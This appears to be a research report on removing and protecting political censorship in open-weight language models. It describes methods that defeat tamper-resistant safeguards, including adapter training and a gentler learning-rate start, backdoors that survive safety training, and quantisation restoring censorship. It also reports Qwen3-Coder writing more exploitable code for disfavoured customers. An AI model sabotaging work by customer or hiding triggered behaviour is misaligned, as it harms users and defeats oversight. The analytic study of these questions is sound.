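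The tests of more permissive policies have a similar flaw, because the labels still require the model to remove the most hateful posts and false health claims. Three of the four medical fine-tuning runs also deserve caution because the researchers ran out of data. Both permissive runs and Mistral's strict one used only 515 to 527 examples, and the examples for the permissive policy mostly trained the model to remove claims.

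Some of the resistance to written instructions does seem real. When instructed to remove claims without mainstream medical support, Llama changed its decision on only 17% of the false health claims it had originally allowed. Telling a model to follow a new policy can fail where training it would work. Someone who instructs a Chinese model to be neutral may therefore change it much less than someone who retrains it. Bladon and Bent found that such an instruction only partly reduced Qwen's preference for China.

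## What removal leaves behind and how it is measured

Retraining corrects a model mainly on the subjects the training examples cover, so anyone removing a political value has to find where it appears before retraining and search again afterwards for anything left. Perplexity, for example, had experts list about 300 censored topics before it retrained R1. The two searches add to the cost of removal, and they can easily cost more than the training run.

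### Finding out what a model censors

The usual method is a fixed list of questions, which goes out of date. Pan and Xu compiled their 145 political questions in June 2023, and Interpretic was still using them to test its edited Qwen model in October 2026. A subject that became sensitive in between would not be on the list.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, automated the search for forbidden topics. Their program begins the model's answer with the opening words of a list of such topics and lets the model continue. Each topic the model lists becomes the starting point for another round. The program then has the model write six requests about each topic and counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

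In a test on Tulu 3, an American model with public safety-training data, the program used 1,000 prompts and found about 30 of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking the model for a list revealed 28, so the program offered little advantage there. On a DeepSeek model, asking revealed none of the subjects that are sensitive in China, while the program found many, including Taiwan, human rights and the pandemic.

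A thousand prompts cost very little, but the program missed about a sixth of the known topics. It also detects only refusals, so it would miss a topic on which the model fluently repeats an official account.

### Censorship that returned after compression

Rager and colleagues also searched a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained model. It refused none of the politically sensitive topics when each weight was stored in 16 bits, but refused ten groups of them when the weights were compressed to 8 bits. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal.

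This kind of compression, called quantisation, is routine because it halves the memory a model needs, in this case from about 140 GB to 70 GB. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but served customers a compressed one, which censored far more. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that rounding the weights may have undone the fine-tuning. An 8-bit format allows at most 256 values for each weight. If the allowed values are 0.001 apart and fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.0400 to 0.0403, rounding returns it to 0.040 and the change is lost. An increase to 0.0406 would survive, because rounding takes the weight to 0.041.

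This works neatly only when weights start on allowed values, and most don't. A weight that starts at 0.0403 and rises by the same 0.0003 crosses the midpoint at 0.0405, so it rounds to 0.041 instead of 0.040. If the starting values are spread evenly, a rise of 0.0003 makes 30% of the weights jump by 0.001 and leaves the other 70% unchanged. The average rise is still 0.0003, so rounding makes the fine-tuning noisier but doesn't reverse it.

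It therefore seems more likely that, as the post also suggests, Perplexity's training produced a fragile change and the rounding errors broke it. The post adds that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so compression might return the weights to their original values. That could matter for the full-size model, but the version that Rager and colleagues searched was built on Meta's Llama. The post presents these explanations as guesses, which anyone could test by comparing how much Perplexity's training changed the weights, which are public from before and after, with the size of the rounding step.

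Testing one copy of a model doesn't show how a compressed copy behaves. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware often use compressed copies made by strangers, and each of those copies needs its own test.

### Why refusal counts mislead

A refusal count misses narrative steering, which Yang and colleagues call state-aligned framing in their audit of models that describe images. In one of their examples, a model describes the photograph of the man facing the tanks as "a military parade", which a search for apologetic phrases would not flag as a refusal.

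Their main test used 200 images, of subjects such as the Hong Kong protests, Xinjiang and party leaders. Seven of the nine models were Chinese, and the other two came from Mistral and Meta. The share of answers with state-aligned framing depended on both the maker and the language:

| Models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Other | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The two Western models were nearly as likely to give the official account in Chinese as the Chinese models were in English, but that is too few models to say much about Western models in general.

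The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. The AI judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 89.2% of labels in a sample of 200 trials. But Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge.

Framing also depended heavily on the task. It was most common, at 36.5%, when the researchers showed no image and asked the model to introduce a person or event by name. For famous images, it persisted even when they reduced the picture to a silhouette, so the models were probably reacting to the subject rather than to visual details. Most trials asked only for a description of what was visible, so the results probably understate how often the models would give an official account of the event itself.

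Across Qwen generations, refusals gave way to steering, so someone tracking only refusals would have thought that Alibaba was gradually removing the censorship.

The choice of questions can also favour one removal method over another. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely. They expect that with questions the model always refused, deleting its refusal direction would have easily beaten every other method. A company that tests its edit on such questions could report excellent results without correcting any false answers.

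### Makers, languages and wording

Pan and Xu's study is the best-known comparison of model makers. They asked nine models the 145 questions, and the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western ones, according to CEIAS, a research institute. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain it. They also warn that their study compares models at only one point in time and can't show that Chinese regulation caused the gap. Many of the models are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

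All nine models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the maker had a larger effect than the language. In Yang and colleagues' results on framing, the two effects were about equal. Switching a Chinese model from English to Chinese added 11.6 percentage points, while the gap between makers was 5.5 points in English and 12.3 in Chinese. The studies used different models and tasks, but it makes sense that refusal would depend more on deliberate training, while framing would depend more on the training text in each language.

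In the most useful study of current models, from the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek R1 was the most favourable to China and xAI's Grok 4.7 the least. But the national groups overlapped, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro was less favourable than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions.

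Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in Chinese models. Fortune reports a similar result from another study, in which the Chinese answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was rated more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time.

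Ozerov also found that telling a model it was deployed in the United States generally made it less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually had the same effect. A company could therefore test an unmodified Chinese model in its own English-language product and wrongly conclude that someone had removed the bias. Some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China but still sometimes showed the original bias.

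Testing a model in one language, as Nous did with Arete, gives little evidence about removal in another. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that methods for making a model forget something rely heavily on surface features of the text, which limits how well they carry over to other languages. Testing in a third language can also mislead. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models will discuss, found in 2025 that Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese and only inconsistently in Finnish. A Finnish test that finds no censorship after removal might therefore have found none before it.

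Changing only the country in a request is a good way to isolate a political response. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* did this and found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. For political requests in general, it found only limited evidence that Chinese and American models differ in how much more often they refuse such requests than other ones.

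Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* paired China-related programming tasks for US agencies with matching tasks about Russia. It reports that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That must be an overstatement or refer to something narrower, because no model in the paper's chart refused more than 80% of the China-related tasks.

### Recovering what a model withholds

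A remover could avoid some of the search by making a model more honest in general. In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on two Qwen3 models, using ten answers to each of their 90 questions.

Three methods worked most reliably. One had the model continue plain text instead of using the usual chat format, since the censorship training probably focused on chat answers. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. The third fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty, in which it answers honestly despite an instruction to deceive, or admits that it deceived someone earlier.

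None of the honesty examples dealt with the censored subjects, so this kind of training doesn't need a list of 300 topics. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but no method removed all the false answers. Honesty training might therefore be an inexpensive first step, followed by topic-specific training for the false answers that remain.

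Casademunt and colleagues also asked a censored model to classify each answer it had just given, and it detected false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model. Someone removing the censorship could therefore build a training set by having the model answer thousands of questions and collecting the answers it marks as false.

These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, so it clearly has the facts. There may be less to recover on a subject that the model always refuses to discuss or that its developers filtered out of the pretraining text.

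### Code that changes with the customer

Political training could also affect tasks unrelated to politics, where someone removing it is less likely to look. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes an October experiment by Hirundo, a company that modifies Chinese models for business customers. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the instructions. The service let users register, log in and store private text. Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits.

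The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private text, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. Asking for secure code didn't help, as 74% of the US contractor's apps were exploitable even with that instruction, compared with 59% for neutral customers.

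Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. If the results include all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gap is about 1 to 21 points, so the gap is probably real for this task but could be very small. The three headline results also use different measures or different comparison groups, which would weaken them if Hirundo chose the comparisons after seeing the data.

This experiment is also hard to generalise from. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it picked for showing the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone put the behaviour there on purpose.

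Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its political alignment. On the company's own 500-question test, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant, and Luria writes that they disappeared.

That claim is too strong, because a test with this many apps would usually miss a remaining gap of five points. One significant gap remained, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the modified model now responding to the type of organisation and no longer to the country. It could equally be part of the original behaviour that the training did not remove.

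Independent evidence for the effect is mixed. Booz Allen also found more vulnerabilities in code for the US government, and Luria says Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130%. The other two affected models had increases of only 20% and 5%, and a fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no change. CrowdStrike, which found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1, used an AI judge to score the code and checked the judge's scores against a person's for 85 answers. The judge was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

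*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result using several approaches. In one, the judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for an increase. The researchers think the fault may be theirs, because they had no security background and didn't have CrowdStrike's full method.

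### Inherited bias in models that don't chat

Companies also build decision models, which score requests rather than answer them, so that other software can decide whether to allow them. Many are based on Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), another Hirundo study, compared several decision models' scores for 496 pairs of requests, one about China and one about somewhere else. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model rated the China-related requests 16 points more deserving of restriction. The difference was 5.1 points for Google's equivalent and almost zero for OpenAI's.

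Perplexity knew the problem well, having removed Chinese censorship from R1 a year and a half earlier, but it still seems to have shipped a product with some Chinese censorship in it. A list of questions about Tiananmen would not have revealed this, because the model doesn't answer questions.

Hirundo's patch reduced the bias by 46% to 82% in the 17 models it modified. A 46% reduction would still leave a 16-point bias at nearly 9 points. Hirundo sells this kind of correction and also designed the test.

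The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The buyer of such a product may not know there is anything to test for.

### Behaviour behind an unknown trigger

The code studies found their effects because the testers guessed what might cause them. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions of the customer, and Booz Allen tried 27. Many of the descriptions named groups or causes that the Chinese government opposes. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so all of these tests could miss one if nobody guessed its trigger.

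The classic evidence that backdoors can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), mostly by researchers at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well except when the prompt contained a certain cue, which triggered harmful behaviour such as writing vulnerable code. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

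This fits the pattern that new examples override old ones only when they bear on the same behaviour. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the model already answers them acceptably, and training has nothing to correct. Someone who knew the trigger could include it in the examples and would probably remove the behaviour with much less effort, so most of the extra effort in removing a backdoor goes into finding the trigger.

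R1 1776 is an accidental example from 2025. Perplexity's training suppressed the censorship without fully removing it, and compressing the model triggered its return. Other researchers have deliberately built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. The gap that remained in Hirundo's modified model may be a weaker example from 2026.

None of this shows that an existing Chinese or Western model contains a deliberate political backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* did not test political values, and it shows only that backdoors can survive particular kinds of training. Someone removing a model's political values who is willing to lose some of its general ability can train it much harder than a developer doing routine safety work.

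Examining a model's activations may help find a trigger that nobody has guessed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the models they came from. The researchers ran ordinary web text through both versions and averaged the differences over the first five tokens. These differences often revealed the subject of the special training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI investigator given these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

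This method is promising, but a developer could easily defeat it, even by accident. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and commercial post-training already mixes many kinds of data. The method also requires the earlier version of the model, which a developer may not publish.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids that requirement by comparing models from different developers. The researchers did not specify what to look for, and the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They then strengthened and weakened the feature and measured the effect on answers to 30 political questions. The method might have shown Perplexity or Nous where to look. It is less likely to reveal a backdoor, because a feature that activates only on a rare trigger may never activate on the text used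 for the comparison.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a behaviour appears in a share $f$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random prompts is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A behaviour that appears in 1% of prompts is almost certain to show up in a test of 1,000 prompts. One that appears in one prompt in a million has only a 0.1% chance of showing up in the same test, and a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 500 tokens per answer and the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, that would cost about $7,500, excluding grading. Arete's whole training run probably cost less than a tenth of that.

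Even this assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. Random testing has almost no chance of finding an arbitrary phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and testing each once would cost about $2.5 billion at the same price.

Political values are easier to test for than behaviour triggered by a hidden phrase. A government that wants to influence ordinary users needs the behaviour to appear when they ask ordinary questions, so the useful triggers are names, places, events and languages that a tester can guess. A hidden phrase makes more sense for sabotaging a particular customer, because the sabotage would need to happen only once.

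A clean result on a large and varied set of political questions is good evidence that a model no longer gives official answers to similar questions. The result applies only to the copy tested, at the same precision and in the same languages. It is very weak evidence about rare triggers or tasks that the test left out. A company that uses a model to write code would do better to attack the finished software, as Hirundo did, because that can expose a weakness whether it was caused by political training, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

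## Training a model to resist later changes

As far as outsiders know, the Chinese models that Perplexity and Nous retrained had no special protection against retraining. A developer who wanted a model's political answers to last could try to protect them before release with tamper-resistant training. Researchers developed this kind of training mainly to stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge that a model's developer had suppressed, such as how to make biological weapons. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

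### How TAR works

TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model as a later user might, then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would weaken the safeguard less. Researchers call each simulated retraining an attack.

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

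$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after an attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works with those weights. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its activations on that text move away from their earlier values. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each goal counts.

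In each round of training, the program copies the weights and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps on the material that the safeguard should block. Every few steps, it tests the copy on similar material that the attack didn't use and works out which change to the weights would have helped preserve the safeguard. It then adds these changes together, adds another that protects the model's ordinary abilities, and applies the total to the original weights. The next round starts from these updated weights.

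Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of 64 training steps would take too much memory, so TAR assumes that the attack shifts the weights by a fixed amount. Suppose a model had a single weight of 1.0, the attack raised it to 1.3, and the safeguard failed above 1.25. The test on the copy would show that the weight should be lower, so TAR might reduce the original to 0.9. The same attack would then raise the weight only to 1.2, and the safeguard would keep working. A longer attack could still push the weight past 1.25.

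To block hazardous knowledge, TAR trains the attacked copy to spread its probability for the next token of hazardous text as evenly as possible across all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried maximizing the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to raise the loss for the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered.

### Tests on hazardous knowledge

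The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, separately for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They tested the result with 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two fields. The attacks varied in training data, learning rate and other settings, and most lasted 500 steps, far more than the 64 that TAR had simulated.

The scores below are the percentages of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. The questions are a proxy for hazardous expertise, and guessing would score 25%. The last column shows how many percentage points the model lost on a general-knowledge test before any attack.

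| Field | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 12.6 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 7.5 |

On average, TAR kept the model's accuracy close to guessing after the attacks, while the attacks restored most of the knowledge that other methods had suppressed. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. A gentler setting in biosecurity lowered it by only 4.8 points, but biosecurity accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

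TAR depends heavily on simulating the right attacks. An early version did badly against attacks that combined hazardous and harmless text, which raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added an attack of this kind to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%. The finished method still had trouble with some attacks that trained a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights, which none of the simulated attacks had done.

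### The experiment on refusals

A separate experiment is closer to political behaviour because its goal was to preserve a way of answering instead of blocking knowledge. Each simulated attack trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. TAR then used the DPO objective to adjust the original model so that the copy would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

The researchers tested the result with five attacks, each of which made ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They then measured how often prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded:

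| Model | Before the attacks | After the attacks | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| With TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

TAR lowered the success rate after the attacks by 8.6 points, but it more than doubled the rate before them. (The paper's main text gives TAR's rate after the attacks as 61.7% instead of 63.9%, which would make the improvement slightly larger.) Tamirisa and colleagues say that the rate before an attack was not their priority. That rate would matter a great deal to a developer protecting political answers, since most people would use the model as released. If the result were similar for political answers, the released model would depart from the official line more often, and the protection would only modestly reduce departures after someone retrained it.

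This experiment ran for only 100 rounds, compared with 750 for hazardous knowledge, so a longer run might do better.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers from Princeton and Google soon found that small changes to the tests could defeat TAR (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). They downloaded the biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released and ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The most successful run of each attack restored accuracy to above 60%, close to the original model's level.

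Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable, and so did raising the learning rate more slowly at the start. The second result suggests how TAR works. The first few steps of an ordinary attack on the protected model make enormous changes to its weights, which may damage the model before it can relearn anything. Raising the learning rate more slowly avoids most of this damage.

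Qi and colleagues also restored much of the biosecurity knowledge by training the model on text that did not contain it, so the model must have kept the knowledge despite its low test score. In an earlier version of the model, putting the questions in the usual chat format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. The later version fixed this problem but refused harmless biology questions too often.

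The average over 26 attacks hides some of these weaknesses. Qi and colleagues found that adapter training largely broke the safeguard, but only two of the biosecurity attacks used adapters, so they barely affect the average. Someone trying to remove a safeguard needs only one attack that works. Qi and colleagues compare testing safeguards with rating safes, where one certificate means a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model is durable should likewise specify the attacker's tools and time.

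Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper in response. They found that a software fault had made the test attacks reuse orders of examples from TAR's training. With the fault fixed, they report consistent resistance for 500 steps but variable results at 1,000, the length that Qi and colleagues used. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long an attacker will keep going. In a master's-level study at MIT, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed or fail depending on its starting point.

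Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in outside tests the best have withstood only several hundred steps.

### Larger comparisons

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight involved fine-tuning, on harmless or harmful data, and one altered the model's internal representations as it ran. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, by no more than 10%.

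The test doesn't count attacks that ruin the model, so it closely matches the definition of removal cost used here. Every model failed, with at least one attack pushing each above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully compliant and convincing answers to harmful requests.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance could reflect lower ability, since a vague or unconvincing answer to a harmful request gets a lower harmfulness score.

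Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR slightly reduced the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models.

Some defences did much better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, using data that was only 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore keep customers from accidentally removing a behaviour when they fine-tune a model for something else, even if it can't prevent deliberate removal.

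The study covered only refusals of harmful requests, and most of its models were small. In preliminary tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to change as 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tried to capture safety and ability in one number. They attacked 11 models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps and multiplied two scores each time:

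$$\text{resistance}(t)=\text{safety}(t)\times\text{ability}(t)$$

Here safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and ability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a useless model from scoring well. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for ability gets 0.09, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.36. The final score combines the results over the whole attack.

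TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. An undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. TAR's safety score averaged 0.917 over the attack, which implies that it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would get about 25% right, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

The exact ranking is unreliable because each test had only 100 questions. Some undefended models also beat all the defended ones, so the score partly reflects what a model could do before the attack.

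This kind of collapse arguably also counts in TAR's favour. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's general ability during an attack. They are right under the definition of removal cost used here, but their argument doesn't justify the ability that a model loses from TAR before anyone attacks it.

Newer defences have better reported results. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulates stronger attacks during training and reports far fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning than with TAR and other methods. These are the developers' own tests, though, and TAR also looked much stronger before outsiders examined it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that defences built against retraining can also fail against cheaper changes that involve no training.

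### Whether the method would work for political values

No published study seems to have tried tamper-resistant training on political content. Research on models' political answers mostly just measures them. For instance, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests when models refuse politically sensitive prompts and leaves the effectiveness of removing those refusals to future work. Whether TAR would protect a political value can therefore only be inferred from experiments on other subjects.

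TAR's best results probably don't carry over to political values. They came from making a model unable to predict hazardous text, which works if nobody needs the model to discuss that subject. But a government that wants a model to give the official account of Taiwan needs it to discuss Taiwan fluently and consistently. The developer would have to train the model to keep giving the official answer instead of a candid one, even after retraining. That is similar to the experiment on refusals, where TAR achieved little.

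A developer could still use the stronger method to block particular facts, such as the army's killing of protesters in 1989. But those facts are easy to find and take only a few sentences to state, so a remover could put them in the training examples. A user could even put them in the prompt, for example by supplying an encyclopedia article about Tiananmen. Casper and colleagues describe a model that could answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant document, even though its developers had kept information on the subject out of its training.

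Political values are also much broader than the knowledge TAR was designed to block. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about a wide range of political figures in six languages. Models that censored an answer usually refused or left out important facts, but rarely did both. A developer would need to protect both behaviours, as well as official framing and favouritism between countries.

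TAR's training can't simulate a separate attack on every combination of topic and language. Perplexity's list of about 300 topics would make 1,800 combinations in six languages, and a run of 750 rounds could cover fewer than half of them. The developer could mix many topics in each simulated attack, and protection might spread from one topic to another, as political shifts often do. But someone removing the values can choose the topics, languages and answer style after seeing the finished model, and TAR did worst against attacks unlike those simulated in training.

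Another problem is that many of the developer's customers choose an open-weight model in order to retrain it. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics text, its economics score rose by 5 points and its hazardous biology score rose by only 2. Ordinary customers could therefore adapt the model without removing the safeguard.

That was an easy case, because economics has little to do with biological weapons. The researchers warn that the model may perform poorly unless customers keep material related to the blocked subject out of their data. A bank can leave out virology, but a political safeguard would be harder to accommodate because a newspaper, school or law firm can't avoid history, borders and governments. Graham and colleagues found that even a few dozen practical business questions could shift a model's politics. A political safeguard that treated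 such data as an attack would interfere with normal use, while one that allowed it might let someone use similar data to remove the safeguard.

A more drastic defence would make this problem worse. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability. None of the tested attacks produced a model that was both harmful and capable. If a developer used the same method to protect an official account of Taiwan, a Taiwanese company might ruin the model by training it on the company's own documents.

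Some evidence also favours the developer. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training a model to show generally beneficial traits produced improvements that persisted better under harmful prompts and fine-tuning. This suggests that a broad disposition can be more durable than a narrow rule, so a general sympathy for one country might outlast a taboo on discussing a particular event. The traits weren't political, though, and the researchers weren't trying to preserve a value that many users would want to remove.

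Intervening during pretraining may make a model more resistant to later changes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that medical knowledge was harder to restore after being suppressed during pretraining than after filtering or later unlearning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that values trained in from the start partly survived further training.

### What protection would cost the developer

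The computing needed for TAR is cheap by a developer's standards but expensive compared with the attack it resists. A 500-step attack normally used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 in total. If each had 256 tokens, the limit for one of the training sets, the attack processed about 8.2 million tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (8.2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{17}$$

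operations, or about 16 minutes on one GPU at the optimistic speed assumed for Arete. At $5 per GPU-hour, the attack would cost about $1.40, or $14 if the GPU ran ten times slower. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

TAR runs 750 rounds of 64 simulated training steps, or 48,000 steps in all. Testing the copy after every fourth step adds roughly 12,000 passes through the model. If each pass takes about as much computing as a training step, the total is 120 times the computing of a 500-step attack and costs between $160 and $1,600. TAR therefore uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to pretrain a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens.

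In one comparison, an attack on an ordinary unlearning method succeeded in fewer than 20 steps, while TAR withstood 1,000. On the optimistic estimate, 20 steps cost about five cents and 1,000 cost less than $3, so even a 50-fold increase isn't much of an obstacle. A remover who used an adapter or a gentler start might pay even less.

Training a model to resist a serious removal effort would cost more. Arete's training run lasted 1,202 steps, longer than any attack TAR has reliably withstood. *Watch your steps* (2025), which uses similar nested training for a different purpose, found that training time rises in proportion to the number of simulated steps. Simulating a run as long as Arete's in each of 750 rounds, with the same tests along the way, would cost about 940 times as much as Arete's run, or roughly $28,000 to $305,000 based on the earlier estimate of $30 to $325 for Arete.

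The developer might be able to spend less, because TAR resisted attacks about eight times as long as the ones it simulated. If that held for a larger model and for political answers, the cost would fall to between $4,000 and $40,000. It would rise again if the first attempt failed or the developer needed separate runs for different topics. A large company could afford any of these sums, but the remover could respond by training for longer.

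Staff time would add to the cost for both the developer, who has to guess which attacks to simulate and write examples for them, and the remover, who has to find settings that work. The remover's work is getting easier to automate. Hossain and colleagues used a program to search through 40 combinations of settings for each attack. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI models can increasingly help with the engineering needed to get around a safeguard.

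The loss of ability would probably hurt a developer more than the cost of computing. TAR lowered Llama's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points in the hazardous-knowledge experiments, and its conversation score by 1.8 points out of 10 in the refusal experiment. Removing political values from R1 and Qwen3.8 caused little measurable loss of ability, though on different tests. Developers release open-weight models partly to win users, who can easily switch to a rival. A company that accepted a loss as large as TAR's would protect its model's political answers but give fewer people a reason to use the model.

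## Building values into pretraining

Tamper-resistant training protects a value that a model has already acquired. A developer could instead try to instill the value during pretraining, by adding text that expresses it or leaving out text that contradicts it. Elasticity predicts that pretraining should outweigh any later training. Most research on both approaches concerns AI safety, so the findings may not transfer directly to political topics such as Taiwan or Tiananmen.

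### Adding documents that show a value

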